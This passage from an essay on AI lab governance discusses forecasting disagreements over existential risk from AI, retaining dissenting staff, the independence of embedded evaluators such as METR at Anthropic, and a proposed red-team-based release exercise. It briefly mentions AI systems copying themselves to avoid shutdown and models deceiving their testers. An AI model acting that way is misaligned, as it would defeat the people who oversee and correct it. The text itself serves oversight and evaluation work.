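Neither side changed its estimates much. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best short-term cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point for two people who are 20 points apart.

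The groups disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such an outcome would happen.

The exercise failed to produce agreement, but it did rule out the idea that the two sides had merely misunderstood each other. It also shows what a lab could gain by doing the same with its critics. Staff who say that a safeguard makes a model acceptable could name in advance the test result that would change their minds. If they cannot name one, executives should know this before relying on their confidence.

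### Keeping dissenters, and protecting them

A lab could also hire people who start from different assumptions, but keeping them matters more than recruiting them. If a lab hires ten sceptics a year and 30% of its sceptics leave each year, it will never have more than about 33. If only 5% leave, it could eventually have 200. Evidence on ordinary teams suggests that hiring for a mix of ages or nationalities would do little. If the lab hired by opinion, applicants would soon learn which opinions get them the job. A lab could more easily borrow people for a few months from fields with their own traditions of thinking about failure, such as aviation or banking security, though they would need time to learn how the models work.

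Protected reporting helps when someone knows that something is wrong but is afraid to say so, as at the IMF. Since January 2026, California has protected frontier developers' employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. These protections don't correct an assumption that everyone shares, because employees can't report a problem they haven't noticed.

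Reports also need a reader who is somewhat independent of the people who want to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. The scores reflect what companies have written down, and some may do more in practice.

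### Evaluators at the next desk

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, although it could veto publication of METR's earlier reviews. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

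Embedded evaluators can see, before a release, what a written report leaves out. They can also track models that staff use internally long before the public gets access. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than checking a single model on the day it comes out.

Evaluators who work among a lab's staff may come to think like them. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, but that precedent is only partly reassuring. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Beim reported that supervisors deferred to the banks and worked in a culture that valued consensus. One supervisor said they had seen colleagues captured within three weeks of starting work at a bank.

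The usual way to keep reviewers independent is to rotate them. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years. An AI evaluator might need to rotate much sooner, since capture set in within three weeks in Beim's example, but someone who leaves after three months has barely learned where to look. One compromise would be to keep some evaluators inside the lab and send all their findings to colleagues who never visit it.

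### Are the outsiders really independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some lab staff. It does not take money from labs but accepts free use of their models. Some of its recent funding came through a RAND Corporation programme that received money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, is married to its president and helped write its pilot risk report. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, and that Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time.

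Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a test for independence that includes owning no shares in the company under evaluation. Some evaluators have agreed on a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1 overlooks recent jobs at a lab, pending job offers, friends and relatives, and donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's example, a lab offers an evaluator a job at four times the salary mid-evaluation. AEF-1 also cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

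These critics are mostly concerned with conflicts of interest. An evaluator with no such conflict could still share the staff's errors if both learned about AI from the same forums, fellowships and friends. They could overestimate risk together as well as underestimate it. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism. People in that movement tend to worry a lot about AI, so a lab and an evaluator that both draw staff from it might exaggerate the same danger.

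METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in at least four reviews since October 2025. That could reflect a shared outlook, or both could be right. METR has also criticized Anthropic's reasoning, which is stronger evidence that METR is independent than the agreement is that it isn't, because an evaluator that only wanted to please a lab would be unlikely to call its case inadequate. But METR could still miss an assumption that people at both organizations make.

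Evaluators from outside the AI safety community can have their own conflicts of interest and may lack relevant expertise. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm with few ties to that community, but the two companies have a commercial partnership, and few consultants have spent years studying how a model might deceive its testers. The people best able to find a flaw in a lab's reasoning often have friends at the lab. Banning all of them could weaken an assessment more through lost expertise than it would improve it through added independence.

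Choosing and paying evaluators differently would deal with some of the conflicts of interest. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this on industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each plant chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. A government or an industry body could assign AI evaluators in the same way, although the pool is small and a judgment about misalignment is harder to repeat than a pollution reading.

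To test whether evaluators share the assumptions of a lab's staff, someone outside both organizations could plant 20 flaws in a practice risk report and give it to each group separately. Suppose the staff miss ten flaws and the evaluators miss eight. If their misses were unrelated, we would expect both groups to miss about four of the same flaws. If the staff also missed all eight of the flaws that the evaluators missed, the evaluators would have caught only two of the staff's ten misses, instead of about six. Some overlap could arise because certain flaws are harder for everyone to find, so an equally skilled team with no ties to the field should read the report too. If that team's misses overlap much less with the staff's, the evaluators probably share the staff's assumptions. The test covers only the kinds of flaw that its designers can think of.

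### One release decision, step by step

Suppose a lab wants to release a model with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. An organizer who doesn't work for the lab picks 24 employees at random: eight who built the model, eight who work on safety and eight other technical staff, with some new recruits in each group. The organizer also picks 12 outsiders: six AI evaluators with ties to the field and six specialists from other fields, such as bank security and aviation safety. All 36 get the same access.

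| Step | What happens | What the organizer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lab and the organizer agree on ten questions that will resolve within weeks, and on the results that would delay the release | The questions and the limits |
| 2 | All 36 people answer privately before seeing any test results | First estimates |
| 3 | Everyone reads the same file of evidence and answers again | Second estimates, and the evidence each person relied on |
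| 4 | Six separate groups, each with four employees and two outsiders, discuss the questions, starting with their highest and lowest estimates | The main arguments, and a third set of private estimates |
| 5 | A hired team attacks the safeguards, and testers run the other checks | The outcomes, and each group's errors |
| 6 | Executives decide, and reply in writing to the strongest objection | The decision and the reply |

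One of the ten questions might be how many of 100 prohibited requests the attack team will get the model to answer. Suppose that after reading the file, the employees' estimates average 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the evaluators' average 5 and the specialists' average 12. The attack team then gets the model to answer 15.

The employees' average squared error is 125, which Page's identity splits into 11² for the error they share and 2² for their disagreement. Averaging their estimates removes only the second part, leaving 97% of the squared error. Asking more employees would not have helped. The specialists had read the same file but were off by only 3.

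One bad estimate could be the result of a surprising event, so the organizer looks at all ten questions. If the employees were as likely to overestimate the danger as to underestimate it, and the questions were unrelated, they would underestimate it on nine or more questions only about 1% of the time. A result like that would reveal a shared error, and comparing the groups would give clues about its cause.

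| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Everyone who read the file is too optimistic | The evidence is misleading |
| Employees and evaluators are too optimistic, but the specialists are not | A shared outlook, or the specialists' greater knowledge of attacks |
| Employees differ at first, then agree on an estimate that is too low after talking | Influence |
| New recruits are already too optimistic before they read the file | Selection, before or during hiring |
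| Employees are accurate and outsiders too pessimistic | Employees know more, and deserve more weight |

The lab could spoil the exercise by choosing easy questions or by telling staff which answers it hopes for. The organizer should therefore have the final say on the questions, keep individual answers anonymous and hold the records, including those from releases that the lab later abandons. If each person spends two days on it, the estimates and discussions take 72 working days, and the lab must also pay the attack team's fee. That is little for a company with thousands of employees, but the exercise might be too slow for one that releases a model every few weeks.

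The organizer should also ask for the chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe within a year, with and without the planned safeguards. As in the survey of recruits suggested earlier, comparing the two answers would separate disagreement about the danger from disagreement about whether it is manageable. Nobody will be able to score these answers, but the results of the ten scored questions offer some guidance on how much to trust them. If employees overestimated their safeguards on nine of the ten, executives have reason to doubt their confidence about the catastrophe too. Employees who predicted the attacks better than the outsiders did have earned only a little more trust, since a catastrophe may depend on something that the attack team never tried.
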